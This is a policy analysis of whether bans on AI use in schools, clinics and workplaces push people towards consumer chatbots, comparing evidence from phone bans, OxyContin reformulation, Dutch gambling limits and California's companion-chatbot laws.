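If pupils at schools with a phone ban used their phones 40 minutes less at school but one minute more over the whole day, they must have used them about 41 minutes more outside school. If the bans caused both differences, the displacement rate is 41 ÷ 40, or about 1.

The true rate could be much lower or higher. Even if the 40 minutes is exact, the confidence interval for the weekday total is consistent with any rate from about 0.3 to 1.8. The study is evidence against the most hopeful possibility, that none of the use moved, because the weekday total would then have been about 40 minutes lower at schools with bans, which is outside the interval.

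A bigger problem is that the study compared different schools at one time instead of following schools as they introduced bans. Schools may have banned phones because their pupils used them heavily, and those pupils would also use them more at home. The researchers' adjustments account for some of this and change the result a lot. Without them, the same calculation gives a rate of about 1.8. Pupils also estimated their own phone use, and those who had broken a ban may have been reluctant to admit it.

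Mental wellbeing was about the same at both kinds of school, as we would expect if it depends on total phone use and the bans left that total unchanged. But pupils typically spent four to six hours a day on their phones, so even without displacement, 40 minutes might have been too little to make a noticeable difference.

In 4English's *School phone bans not enough to cut screen time alone, researchers say*, Thomas, a pupil at a school with phone pouches, said he was sometimes "making up time" on his phone when he got home. Freya, who is in his year, said her screen time had gone up "a little bit", but her parents made her finish her homework first.

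A ban may also reduce the habit elsewhere, an effect called diffusion of benefits. *Disconnect To Reconnect*, a study of Dutch secondary schools, found that students under a full phone ban were less likely than those under a partial ban to spend three or more hours a day on screens in their free time. This evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked at boys and girls separately, though that may only reflect the smaller groups.

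### Locked pouches in American schools

The largest American study shows that a strict ban can greatly reduce phone use in school, but it didn't measure what happened at home. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted magnetic phone pouches in the 2023 to 2025 school years with similar schools that did not. Students lock their phones in the pouches when they arrive and open them when they leave.

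Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% after their school adopted phone pouches. Part of that fall probably had other causes, because the share also dropped by 25 percentage points at schools without pouches, some of which had introduced milder rules. The pouches may therefore have accounted for closer to 23 points than to 48. Teachers were also describing earlier conditions from memory.

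Location data, a more objective check, showed that phone signals from school buildings fell by roughly 30% by the third year. Students' use probably fell by more, because the data include teachers' phones and can pick up phones left on inside pouches.

We can't calculate a displacement rate from these results, because the signals came only from school buildings and the teachers described only what they saw there. Average test scores barely changed, which could mean that students moved much of their phone use to the evening, or that they swapped phones for other distractions in class, such as laptops or one another.

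The pouch study also suggests that one year may be too soon to judge a ban. In the first year, suspensions rose by about 16% and students reported lower wellbeing. By the third year, the effect on suspensions had faded and wellbeing was higher than it would have been without pouches. The early fall in wellbeing came mainly from schools that adopted pouches late and the recovery from schools that adopted them early, so the improvement may partly reflect differences between schools. If the one-year AI bans in New York and Los Angeles follow the same pattern, officials will have to decide whether to renew them before any improvement appears.

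A phone ban can also fail to reduce phone use at school, in which case any increase at home can't be displacement from school. Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) report in *A year later what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* that American teenagers' phone use at school rose during the 2025–26 school year, although nearly all their schools had some kind of ban. It rose least under the strictest rules.

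### Which of these bans do AI bans resemble?

An AI ban in schools is more like a phone ban than a smoking ban. Pupils can easily wait until the end of the school day to use their phones or to ask a chatbot to write an essay, and they already own the device they need.

The English displacement rate of about 1 still shouldn't be applied to AI. Scrolling through videos has no natural end, so a pupil can always make up the lost time later, whereas an AI exercise that a teacher sets in class usually ends with the lesson. Phone bans are therefore a better guide to AI use for essays and other homework than for class exercises.

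The effect of a ban also depends on how much of the use happens inside the institution. *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths* recorded the phone use of 79 young Americans, who spent 2.2 hours of the school day on their phones, or 28.5% of their daily total. A perfectly enforced phone ban with no displacement would cut their total use on a school day by at most that share. School AI bans probably cover an even smaller share of pupils' AI use, because pupils do most of their homework elsewhere.

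Smoking bans had an advantage over most AI bans because other people at home could notice the habit and object to it. A mother can smell smoke and send a father outside, but she may never know that her child used a chatbot for an essay. Many parents in the Understanding America Study seemed not to have noticed. A therapy client who talks to ChatGPT alone at night is even less likely to face an objection.

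Smokers also had a reason to change their behaviour to protect other people. The closest parallel in AI is at work, where an employee who pastes a client's records into a personal chatbot account puts the client at risk. If employers explain a ban as a way to protect clients, some staff may also become more careful with their personal accounts, which would be a diffusion of benefits. This is a guess based on the smoking studies, since nobody has measured it. The same appeal would be weaker in schools, because a pupil who uses AI for an essay mostly harms his own learning.

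Bans on AI therapy look more like the soda bans, which removed one drink from vending machines but left similar ones. A state can remove products sold as therapy and still leave general-purpose chatbots available. Nevada's law is the clearest example. School bans have the same weakness if they block chatbots but leave AI summaries in search results.

Smoking bans arrived when public opinion was moving in their favour. Adda and Cornaglia cite Gallup polls in which support for a total ban in restaurants rose from 20% of Americans in 1985 to 54% in 2005. People who smoked at home were going against a growing consensus. AI use is still spreading quickly, and many pupils hear from their school that AI is harmful and from a parent's employer that everyone needs to learn it, so a ban at school or work will probably do less to change what people do at home than the smoking bans did.

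## What happened when legal supplies of drugs and gambling were cut?

After the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, made the tablets harder to misuse in 2010, heroin deaths rose enough that total opioid deaths don't seem to have fallen. When the Netherlands limited deposits at licensed gambling sites in 2024, some gambling probably moved to unlicensed ones, but the official estimates are too rough to show how much. The drug case suggests that a shift to substitutes can cancel out a restriction's benefits. But that shift depended on addiction and a deadlier substitute, and most AI uses involve neither.

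### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin releases its dose slowly, and people who misused it crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed their tablets as prescribed could carry on as before. A school does something similar if it sets its chatbot to refuse to write essays but still explain algebra. Most pupils lose nothing, but those who wanted essays have a reason to look for another chatbot.

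The new OxyContin tablets reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new tablets pushed people towards heroin, and the rise began immediately. A nationwide trend, such as cheaper heroin, wouldn't by itself produce that pattern. It could still have arisen if heroin dealers happened to expand in the same states at the same time.

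In an earlier version of their paper, Alpert and colleagues attributed "a substantial share" of the rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new tablets. In the published version, they describe the heroin epidemic as "largely due" to the tablets.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths also grew faster in areas where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimate that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablets prevented, so combined deaths did not fall. Alpert and colleagues are a little more cautious. They found less evidence of a fall in total opioid deaths than of a rise in heroin deaths, and suggest that some people may have moved to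 other opioids, including fentanyl, which is even more dangerous.

There could be one heroin death for each prevented death even if only some of the people who misused OxyContin switched to heroin. Suppose, for illustration, that heroin is four times as deadly per user as OxyContin. If a quarter of the people who gave up OxyContin switched, the heroin deaths would equal the deaths prevented, so 0.25 would be both the displacement rate and the break-even rate. A small amount of displacement can cancel the benefit of a restriction when the substitute is much worse.

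Other restrictions may have contributed to the switch. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, suggests that falling shipments of prescription opioids may have done more than the new OxyContin to shift deaths there from prescription to illicit drugs. Pharmacies in the state received large quantities of hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller, so a change to OxyContin alone would have mattered less than elsewhere. This makes it less certain which restriction moved people in West Virginia to illicit drugs, but it doesn't cast doubt on the switch itself.

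In October 2014 the US government moved hydrocodone combination products into a stricter legal category, so patients needed a new prescription each time instead of a refill. Researchers can look for displacement after such a change on online drug markets, where sellers post their listings openly. Even a sharp rise in online sales wouldn't be enough to calculate a displacement rate, because some buyers may never have had a prescription, and a patient who buys tablets from a neighbour wouldn't appear in online sales data. It is also uncertain how well these markets represent the illicit trade as a whole, a question that *Nonmedical prescription psychiatric drug use and the darknet* examines for psychiatric drugs.

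Deaths in the first years after a restriction are a poor guide to its long-run effects, because most of them are among people who were already using the drug. Tablets that are hard to crush may keep some people from ever starting to misuse opioids, and that benefit could take years to show in the death figures. The harm can also grow, since people who switched to heroin in 2011 were more exposed to fentanyl later. In the long run, the restriction could therefore prevent more deaths than it causes, or fewer.

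Policymakers continued to favour tamper-resistant opioids. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Evans and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration had made developing them a national priority and that five states required insurers to cover them. The researchers warn that the benefits are "easily undone" when substitutes are readily available. Alpert told the American Economic Association that addressing the underlying demand through addiction treatment and medication might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

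### How regulators count unlicensed gambling

Gambling regulators have to watch for displacement constantly, because gamblers can easily switch from licensed websites to unlicensed ones. Their main measure is channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed suppliers. They can calculate it by number of players or by money, usually the amount people stake minus their winnings.

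Licensed gambling is easy to measure because licensed companies have to report it, but estimates of unlicensed gambling are mostly guesswork. Unlicensed suppliers hide behind opaque legal structures in distant places and don't cooperate with research, according to the Dutch gambling regulator's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026).

The Dutch regulator estimates how many people gamble online using data it buys from GfK, a market research company whose software records which websites and apps about 6,000 panel members use. Only about 300 of them gamble online. The regulator estimates that in an average month in the second half of 2025, 480,000 people gambled only on licensed sites, 30,000 only on unlicensed ones and 20,000 on both. That puts channelisation, the share of players who use licensed sites, at 91% or 95%, depending on how one counts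 the people who use both. But if the panel has the same mix, the estimate of 30,000 is based on fewer than 20 panel members.

The regulator estimates the money spent on unlicensed sites from the number of Google searches for them. By this method, licensed sites received only 53% of the money over the same six months. If both estimates are right, the average customer of an unlicensed site loses nearly €1,800 a month, roughly nine times the €200 lost by the average customer of a licensed one. Heavy gamblers have the most reason to avoid limits, which could explain some of the gap. The panel may also miss many of them, since someone with a gambling problem may not want a research company watching their browsing.

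Suppliers can manipulate the search figures too. In the uncorrected data, the unlicensed market appeared to quadruple within months and then halve. The Dutch regulator traced the swings to three suppliers, which it suspected of inflating their search numbers, and removed them from the data.

Sweden's official estimate is higher and steadier. At the government's request, the regulator, Spelinspektionen (2026), estimated the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators at 86% in 2023 and 84% in 2025. SBC News (2026) reports that the result depends heavily on the method. For online casino gambling in 2025, the licensed share was 81% based on player surveys and 68% based on web traffic. For sports betting, it was 89% based on surveys and 95% based on web traffic. The official figure also excludes a group of platforms that received 35% of visits to unlicensed sites, because many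 of them offer other services.

The people who pay for an estimate often have an interest in the result. ATG, a Swedish betting company, estimates channelisation (the share of gambling that takes place with licensed companies) at about 73%, according to Parameter, a news site. Licensed companies can use a low figure to argue that strict rules and high taxes drive customers away. Regulators, who commission or buy the data for the official estimates, may prefer a high figure because it suggests that licensing works. These interests don't show that any estimate is wrong, but it helps to know who produced each one.

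### The Dutch deposit limits

Since October 2024, licensed Dutch gambling sites have had to cap each customer's monthly deposits, minus withdrawals. The cap is €700, or €300 for players aged 18 to 24 (SBC News, 2026). The ordinary limit applies to each account, and players who want to deposit more have to share details of their income (Focus Gaming News, *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*). Licensed online revenue fell by 18.5% in 2025, after growing by 4.9% in 2024 (Kansspelautoriteit, *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025*, 2026).

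The tax on gambling also rose, from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Licensed sites may have passed on the cost through smaller bonuses or worse odds, which would also have driven players away. The regulator blames both the limits and the tax for the fall in revenue.

Several estimates of the licensed share of money have appeared since 2024, and they don't fit together.

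| Period covered | When the estimate appeared | Licensed share of money |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2024 | 87% |
| Early 2025 | April 2026 | About 49% |
| First half of 2025 | April 2026 | 56% |
| Second half of 2025 | April 2026 | 53% |
| All of 2024 | October 2026 | 54% |
| All of 2025 | October 2026 | 59% |

Most of the drop from 87% must come from changes in the estimates, not in what gamblers did, so comparing the first two rows would overstate how far the limits drove gamblers away. The regulator now puts the share for the whole of 2024 at 54%, although the limits applied only in the last three months of that year.

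Even a genuine fall in channelisation, the share of gambling money that goes to licensed sites, doesn't necessarily mean that gamblers moved to unlicensed ones. If licensed sites had 54% of the money in 2024 and then lost 18.5% of their revenue, their share would have dropped to 49% even if unlicensed sites had gained no revenue. The 49% that worried people in the industry is therefore about what we would expect without displacement. Similarly, if a school AI ban leads pupils to use AI less in class and as much at home as before, home use becomes a larger share of the total.

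The newest official figures suggest the opposite. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026), a trade-press article, reports October estimates that put the licensed share of revenue at 54% for 2024 and 59% for 2025. Combined with the fall in licensed revenue, these estimates imply that spending on unlicensed sites dropped by about a third, from roughly €1.26 billion to €0.84 billion. That would be a diffusion of benefits, with unlicensed gambling falling alongside licensed gambling. But the regulator's April report had described spending on unlicensed sites as growing steadily. The figures therefore don't establish whether the unlicensed market grew or shrank, and they can't be used to calculate a displacement rate.

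There is better evidence that some players moved from one licensed site to another. The average player visited 2.8 licensed sites in the second half of 2024 and 3.2 a year later. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the number of accounts used each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, although the number of players didn't rise. The regulator suspects that some people opened more accounts to get round the limit on each account. These people still have some protection, because every licensed site must check the national register of people who have excluded themselves from gambling.

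Average losses per player at licensed sites fell from €160 a month in the first half of 2024 to €124 in the second half of 2025. Part of this drop is probably a success, but the average would also fall if the heaviest gamblers left for unlicensed sites, and the GfK panel suggests that more people now gamble only on those.

The licensed market's revenue has since recovered somewhat, rising by about 11% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, to around €670 million. The regulator thinks the men's football World Cup may be partly responsible, so the rise isn't good evidence that players came back from unlicensed sites.

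### Norway's slot machines

In July 2007 Norway removed slot machines from places such as shops and cafés, and studies found little sign that players had replaced them with other gambling. Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that gamblers will always find another way to gamble.

How people came to gamble helps explain the difference from the Dutch case. A slot machine beside a supermarket exit attracts people who came to buy milk, many of whom had no particular wish to gamble before they saw it. A Dutch player who reaches a €700 limit has already chosen a site, opened an account and spent a lot of money there. Norwegians in 2007 also had no smartphones on which to open an online casino in the same shop, so removing the machines might displace more gambling today. *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the Norwegian regulator Lotteritilsynet,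 is partly about channelisation at the two companies with exclusive rights to offer certain kinds of gambling.

An AI exercise that a teacher sets in class is more like Norway's slot machines, because pupils encounter it without looking for it. Norway's experience suggests that much of this use would stop after a ban. A pupil who relies on a chatbot for every essay is more like the Dutch gambler who has reached the limit, and may look for a chatbot elsewhere.

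### How well do these cases fit AI?

The table compares each substitute with a consumer chatbot that someone might use after losing an AI tool at school, at work or in a clinic.

| Feature | Heroin, after OxyContin changed | Unlicensed gambling sites | Consumer chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the users dependent? | Many are | About 9% of Dutch online gamblers are at high risk of addiction | Probably few, though some are strongly attached |
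| What does it cost? | Little, compared with misusing prescription opioids | Suppliers can avoid Dutch gambling tax | Often nothing |
| Is it legal and easy to find? | Illegal, and users need a dealer | Often illegal, but easy to find | Usually legal and already on the user's phone |
| Is it more dangerous? | Yes, partly because the dose is uncertain | Yes, because limits and exclusions don't apply | It depends on the use |
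| Can the restriction keep people from starting? | Possibly | Perhaps, judging by Belgium | Mainly young children |

People in opioid withdrawal are physically ill and will take serious risks to make it stop, whereas losing a school chatbot doesn't put pupils in that position. An essay deadline still gives a pupil a strong motive to find another chatbot, but the deadline passes, and the pupil can write the essay without one. The closest AI cases are probably people attached to a particular chatbot. Someone who talks to a therapy app every night may look for a replacement the evening it disappears, and the people most likely to do so may be those in the worst state.

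In Sweden, people who have signed up to be barred from gambling increasingly turn to unlicensed sites, according to Parameter. They had wanted to stop, but the unlicensed sites let them get around their own ban. If AI therapy bans have a similar effect, the average client could do well while a small group of heavy users ends up with less protection than before.

Price and convenience make switching easier for AI users than for opioid users. Many people switched from OxyContin to heroin even though they had to find a dealer and risk arrest. A pupil or employee only has to open an app. AI users have a weaker motive than people who are addicted to opioids but face almost no obstacle, so we can't tell from the drug studies whether the displacement rate for an AI ban would be lower or higher than the rate for OxyContin.

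Heroin's low price made it attractive to people who could no longer misuse OxyContin. Price will rarely keep people from using chatbots either, because the free versions are good enough for most homework and many office tasks. A regulator could raise the price with a tax, as governments do with cigarettes, but people who use chatbots harmlessly would also pay it.

The law deters some people from using heroin. It may also deter a few from unlicensed gambling, although the Swedish Gambling Authority (Spelinspektionen, 2025) points out that some of it is legal in Sweden. The law does not deter a client in Illinois from using ChatGPT, or a pupil from using it at home, though a teacher or parent may have set a rule against it. An employee, however, can lose their job for pasting company files into a private account.

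People have less reason to lie about AI use than about illegal drug use, but they still have some, because much of the AI use that matters in schools and offices breaks a rule. Drug researchers can also use death certificates, which can record heroin found in someone's blood whether or not the person would have admitted to using it. Nobody keeps a similarly reliable record of essays written by chatbots.

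The opioid case is most misleading for AI on the relative danger of the substitute. Heroin is so much more dangerous than a prescription tablet that a fairly small amount of switching could cancel the benefit of the reformulated OxyContin. A consumer chatbot, however, may run on the same model as the tool a school has banned. If homework help from the two is equally harmful, the ban would fail to reduce harm only if nearly all of the use moved to the consumer chatbot.

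The opioid case is more relevant to supervised therapy tools and confidential data, because in both cases moving to consumer products removes a safeguard. That loss matters only if the safeguard existed in practice. If a clinic's staff never read its chatbot's conversations with clients, a client loses little by using a consumer chatbot at home instead.

Restrictions often do more for people who haven't started gambling or using drugs than for those who have. In Belgium, first-time online gamblers fell by 43% in 2025, after the minimum age rose to 21 (Tupikova, 2026, *Belgium's First-Time Online Gamblers Fell 43% in 2025 as Revenue Rose*). Total revenue still rose because existing customers spent more. The figures come from the Belgian regulator and may not include 19-year-olds who began on unlicensed sites, so some of the drop could be people gambling there instead. An evaluator who looked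 only at revenue would have missed the fall in new gamblers, which may be the policy's main benefit.

Most AI bans come too late to prevent many people from starting. About 70% of American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, so a high school ban mainly affects existing users. New York's moratorium has a better chance of delaying first use among its youngest pupils. A seven-year-old who has no phone and never encounters a chatbot in class may well start using chatbots later than a child whose teacher introduces them, though nobody has measured this.

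Clinics could have a similar influence on adults. Some clients would never think of telling a chatbot about their marriage until a therapist recommended one, but once used to the idea, they may later turn to ChatGPT as well. A ban on the clinic's chatbot would then lower outside use among new clients and raise it among clients who already relied on the chatbot. An evaluation should report these two groups separately, because large effects in opposite directions could average out to nearly zero.

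### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between the OxyContin case and the AI bans is how much outside use there was before the restriction. Heroin deaths changed direction within about a month of the new OxyContin tablets, which made the effect fairly easy to see. Chatbot use was already growing fast before any of the AI bans, so we would expect it to rise in the month after a ban anyway. The method that Evans, Lieber and Power used for heroin would therefore work badly for AI bans.

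The approach of Alpert and colleagues is more promising. Researchers could compare school districts by how much their pupils used the school's AI tools before a ban. If the ban moves use to the home, home use should rise most in the districts where pupils had used those tools most. The comparison would work even in a changing market, as long as home use would otherwise have grown at about the same rate in districts with heavy and light school use. That condition could easily fail, because pupils who use AI a lot at school may also be the ones whose home use is growing fastest. Researchers would need to check trends from before the ban, and they would need good records of earlier use, which New York's officials have admitted they mostly lack.

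Regulators also have far more power over consumer AI than over heroin or unlicensed casinos. They can't make heroin dealers label doses. Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the Dutch gambling regulator, argues that his agency can't deal with unlicensed sites effectively without help from the rest of Europe, because the suppliers and the infrastructure they use are international (Driessen, 2026, in *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well-known companies with offices, lawyers and a lot to lose, so a legislature can require them to change how their chatbots treat a teenager or a person in crisis.

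These companies also have records of how people use their products. A regulator could, in principle, ask OpenAI whether conversations about mental health rose faster in Illinois than in Indiana after August 2025. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, has to estimate unlicensed gambling from search traffic because it can't expect unlicensed suppliers to answer honestly. Privacy law and the difficulty of classifying conversations would limit what an AI company could report.

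This advantage could shrink. Some AI models are free for anyone to download, and a small company in another country can build an app on one without telling any regulator. If the rules for the big chatbots became much stricter, some users would probably move to apps like that. Regulators would then face roughly the problem Groothuizen describes, because they couldn't easily find the suppliers and could only guess about the users.

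## How can AI rules be written to anticipate displacement?

A legislator who expects a ban to push people towards consumer products can define the rule by what a product does, put safety duties on consumer products, keep a supervised version available, or restrict consumer products for a few hours or for one age group. These designs suit different aims. There is hardly any evidence yet on how much displacement each one prevents, so anyone who tries one should plan to measure the displacement.

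### Rules that follow the function

Under the European Commission's current guidelines, an employer can avoid the EU's ban on reading employees' emotions by analysing transcripts instead of voices. Horiuchi proposes a legal trigger that would ignore the source of the data. It applies when three conditions hold:

- Software produces or materially shapes a score, label, alert or other output.
- Someone presents or uses that output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
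- The output can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

A company can't escape the second condition by renaming its product. If a vendor sells an "engagement score" and managers use it to judge who is unhappy, the condition still applies. The score doesn't have to be accurate, since someone can lose a job over a wrong one.

The trigger determines only whether duties apply, and further questions determine how strict they are. Suppose an employer scores call transcripts for anger and uses the scores to decide promotions. Because the scores affect a major decision, the employer would face the strictest of three tiers of duties. It would have to validate the scores for that purpose, get an independent review, let employees contest the results and give a human reviewer real authority to disregard them.

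If the software were used to detect depression instead, the proposal would presumptively prohibit it, because mental health is one of Horiuchi's "core attributes" and an employee can hardly refuse the analysis without risking their job. Anger on a single call is probably a momentary reaction, which doesn't count as a core attribute. The proposal treats both cases the same way whether the software analyzes voices or text.

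Horiuchi intends the scheme to supplement existing bans. If the EU adopted it and kept its current ban, a vendor that switched from voices to text would move from a forbidden practice to a heavily regulated one. The vendor would still have some reason to switch, though much less than now. The scheme is also untested, and Horiuchi describes its thresholds as provisional.

A California law works similarly for some workplace decisions. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Among other things, the bill proposed to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Switching from voices to text would not avoid such a rule. But an employer might get around the word "solely" by having a manager approve every decision without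 really reviewing it.

The main objection to function-based rules is that they can cover far too much. Horiuchi's trigger handles this fairly well because it applies only when there is an output about a person's mind. It doesn't cover a spelling assistant unless someone turns the user's writing into, say, a personality profile, or a heart-rate reading unless the software reports it as anxiety.

"Therapy" and "tutoring" are harder to define because a conversation can serve as either without producing a score. Some state therapy laws use definitions broad enough that they could restrict meditation apps, while others are so narrow that they miss a chatbot that comforts someone all night. Tutoring may be even harder to define, because a chatbot that explains fractions to a 12-year-old does the same thing for a parent who has forgotten them. A rule based only on function would cover both.

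Legislators can avoid some displacement by forbidding particular acts instead of a whole activity. Horiuchi calls this the most serious alternative to the trigger and accepts that it should take priority wherever a law can define the harmful act directly. California's second chatbot statute, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", takes this approach with children. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. The chatbot may comfort a child after a bad day but shouldn't assess the child for depression.

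Some cases would still be unclear, such as a chatbot reply that includes "this sounds like anxiety" and suggests a breathing exercise. To find such cases, a company would also need software that examines children's private conversations. That intrusion seems justified to prevent serious harm, but not to find out whether somebody is being tutored.

### Duties on consumer products

A legislature that expects a ban to move people to consumer products can also require those products to be safer. This raises the break-even rate, which is the share of the banned use that can move to consumer products before the ban increases total harm. For example, suppose a use does twice as much harm in a consumer product as it does in a school, workplace or clinic. The break-even rate is then 0.5. If safety duties cut the harm in the consumer product to 1.25 times, the rate rises to 0.8.

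California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, set modest duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that the law requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for suicidal content that includes referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit material.

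The weakness was the word "knows". Child-safety groups complained in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* that companies could easily say they didn't know who was a minor. Adam's Law closes most of that gap by requiring an operator either to determine users' ages, mainly from signals that a phone's operating system or app store provides, or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

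From July 1, 2027, a companion chatbot that accepts children must by default:

- keep no lasting memory of a child's conversations, with some exceptions from age 16;
- send no push notifications;
- end a continuous session after one hour;
- stop after two hours of chatting a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and a parent can also block access for a child under 16. Under the law's text, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a less flexible rule, reporting that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

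The two-hour limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls. A child who uses up two hours on ChatGPT can therefore open Gemini and start again, much as Dutch gamblers can open accounts on several licensed sites. The limit may still help, because changing chatbots interrupts a long conversation and the new chatbot has no record of it. But a researcher who looked at a single company's records would overestimate the fall in use.

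The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and new California laws normally take effect on January 1, but the replacement duties don't start until July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, neither statute will require operators to send minors break reminders in the first half of 2027, though the suicide protocol will still apply.

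Exemptions can also cause displacement. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. If a law covered companionship apps but not a large company's general-purpose chatbot, children could switch to the chatbot without either company breaking the law.

### Could strict duties shut minors out?

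In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*.

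This worry was reasonable, because almost any general-purpose chatbot can say something harmful if a user tries for long enough. A cautious company might therefore have excluded minors, and some of them would then have lied about their age and used the adult version, which has fewer protections. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features and would still have allowed educational tools. The dispute is about how courts would have interpreted "foreseeably capable", and it can't now be settled.

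Adam's Law mostly requires companies to take reasonable measures rather than guarantee how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI supported it, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". But a company can avoid most of the duties, including a crisis protocol for children, parental controls and safety audits, by barring children. It still has to determine users' ages and publish an explanation of how it does so. A small company may well decide to bar children rather than meet the other duties. Character.AI had already announced a ban on under-18s after several lawsuits.

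Children who lose access to one of these products may move to a large general-purpose chatbot with better protections, which would be welcome, or to an obscure app that doesn't comply with California law. A regulator could survey former users to find out where they went.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law includes much of what Ambrose recommends. But parental controls help least when parents don't know their child uses a chatbot, so default settings probably matter more.

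### Is there any evidence that the duties work?

It is too early to say what the companion-chatbot laws have achieved. Operators don't have to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention their first annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027. Even then, a rise in crisis referrals could mean that chatbots have become better at detecting distress, that more people are using them, or that more users are in distress. A count of referrals also doesn't show whether anyone called the helpline.

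Companies have added protections since 2025, including OpenAI's parental controls and Meta's limits on which chatbots teenagers can use. The Assembly committee links these changes to lawsuits and growing concern about children. If children are safer in 2026 than they were in 2024, SB 243 may account for only a small part of the improvement.

Safety audits could eventually provide better evidence. Under Adam's Law, large operators need an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The June draft would have let qualified researchers see anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish annual findings. The final law has neither provision. It keeps the reports that reach the attorney general confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary, which makes it harder to learn whether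 the duties work.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal online safety laws and age verification. A narrower House draft, covered in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws,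 according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Child-safety bills have moved separately. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) explained that the House approved a package in June, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which also deal with chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Congress doesn't appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, so state chatbot laws still apply.

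The effect of a federal pre-emption clause on displacement depends heavily on its wording. A ban on state laws about developing models would probably leave most of Adam's Law in force, because that law regulates how companies offer chatbots to children. A clause that overrode state AI laws more broadly could remove the duties they place on consumer products. State bans on AI use in schools and therapy would be more likely to survive, because states would presumably still run schools and license therapists. People who lost a supervised tool would then move to consumer products that states could no longer make safer. A federal duty of care could make up for this, but only if it was at least as strong as the state rules it replaced.

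### Keeping a supervised route open

An approved tool can reduce displacement by giving people something better than the consumer product. New York's small high-school pilots take this approach, as do companies that ban private accounts but supply their own chatbot. Gambling regulators use the same reasoning when they license betting sites to keep gamblers away from unlicensed ones.

One objection to approving an AI use is that approval also attracts people who would otherwise have stopped or never started. Whether this matters depends on how many people it attracts and how much harm the approved tool does.

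Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete ban leads 40 pupils to use a consumer chatbot, which does two units of harm to each of them. If the school offered an approved tool, 30 of the 40 would switch to it, but 60 pupils who would have used nothing would also start using it. If the approved tool does half a unit of harm per pupil, total harm falls from 80 units to 65 (10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5). If it does one unit, total harm rises to 110. So an approved tool that attracts many new users needs to be much safer than the consumer product to reduce total harm. If it helps pupils, as a well-designed tutor might, the new users are a further benefit.

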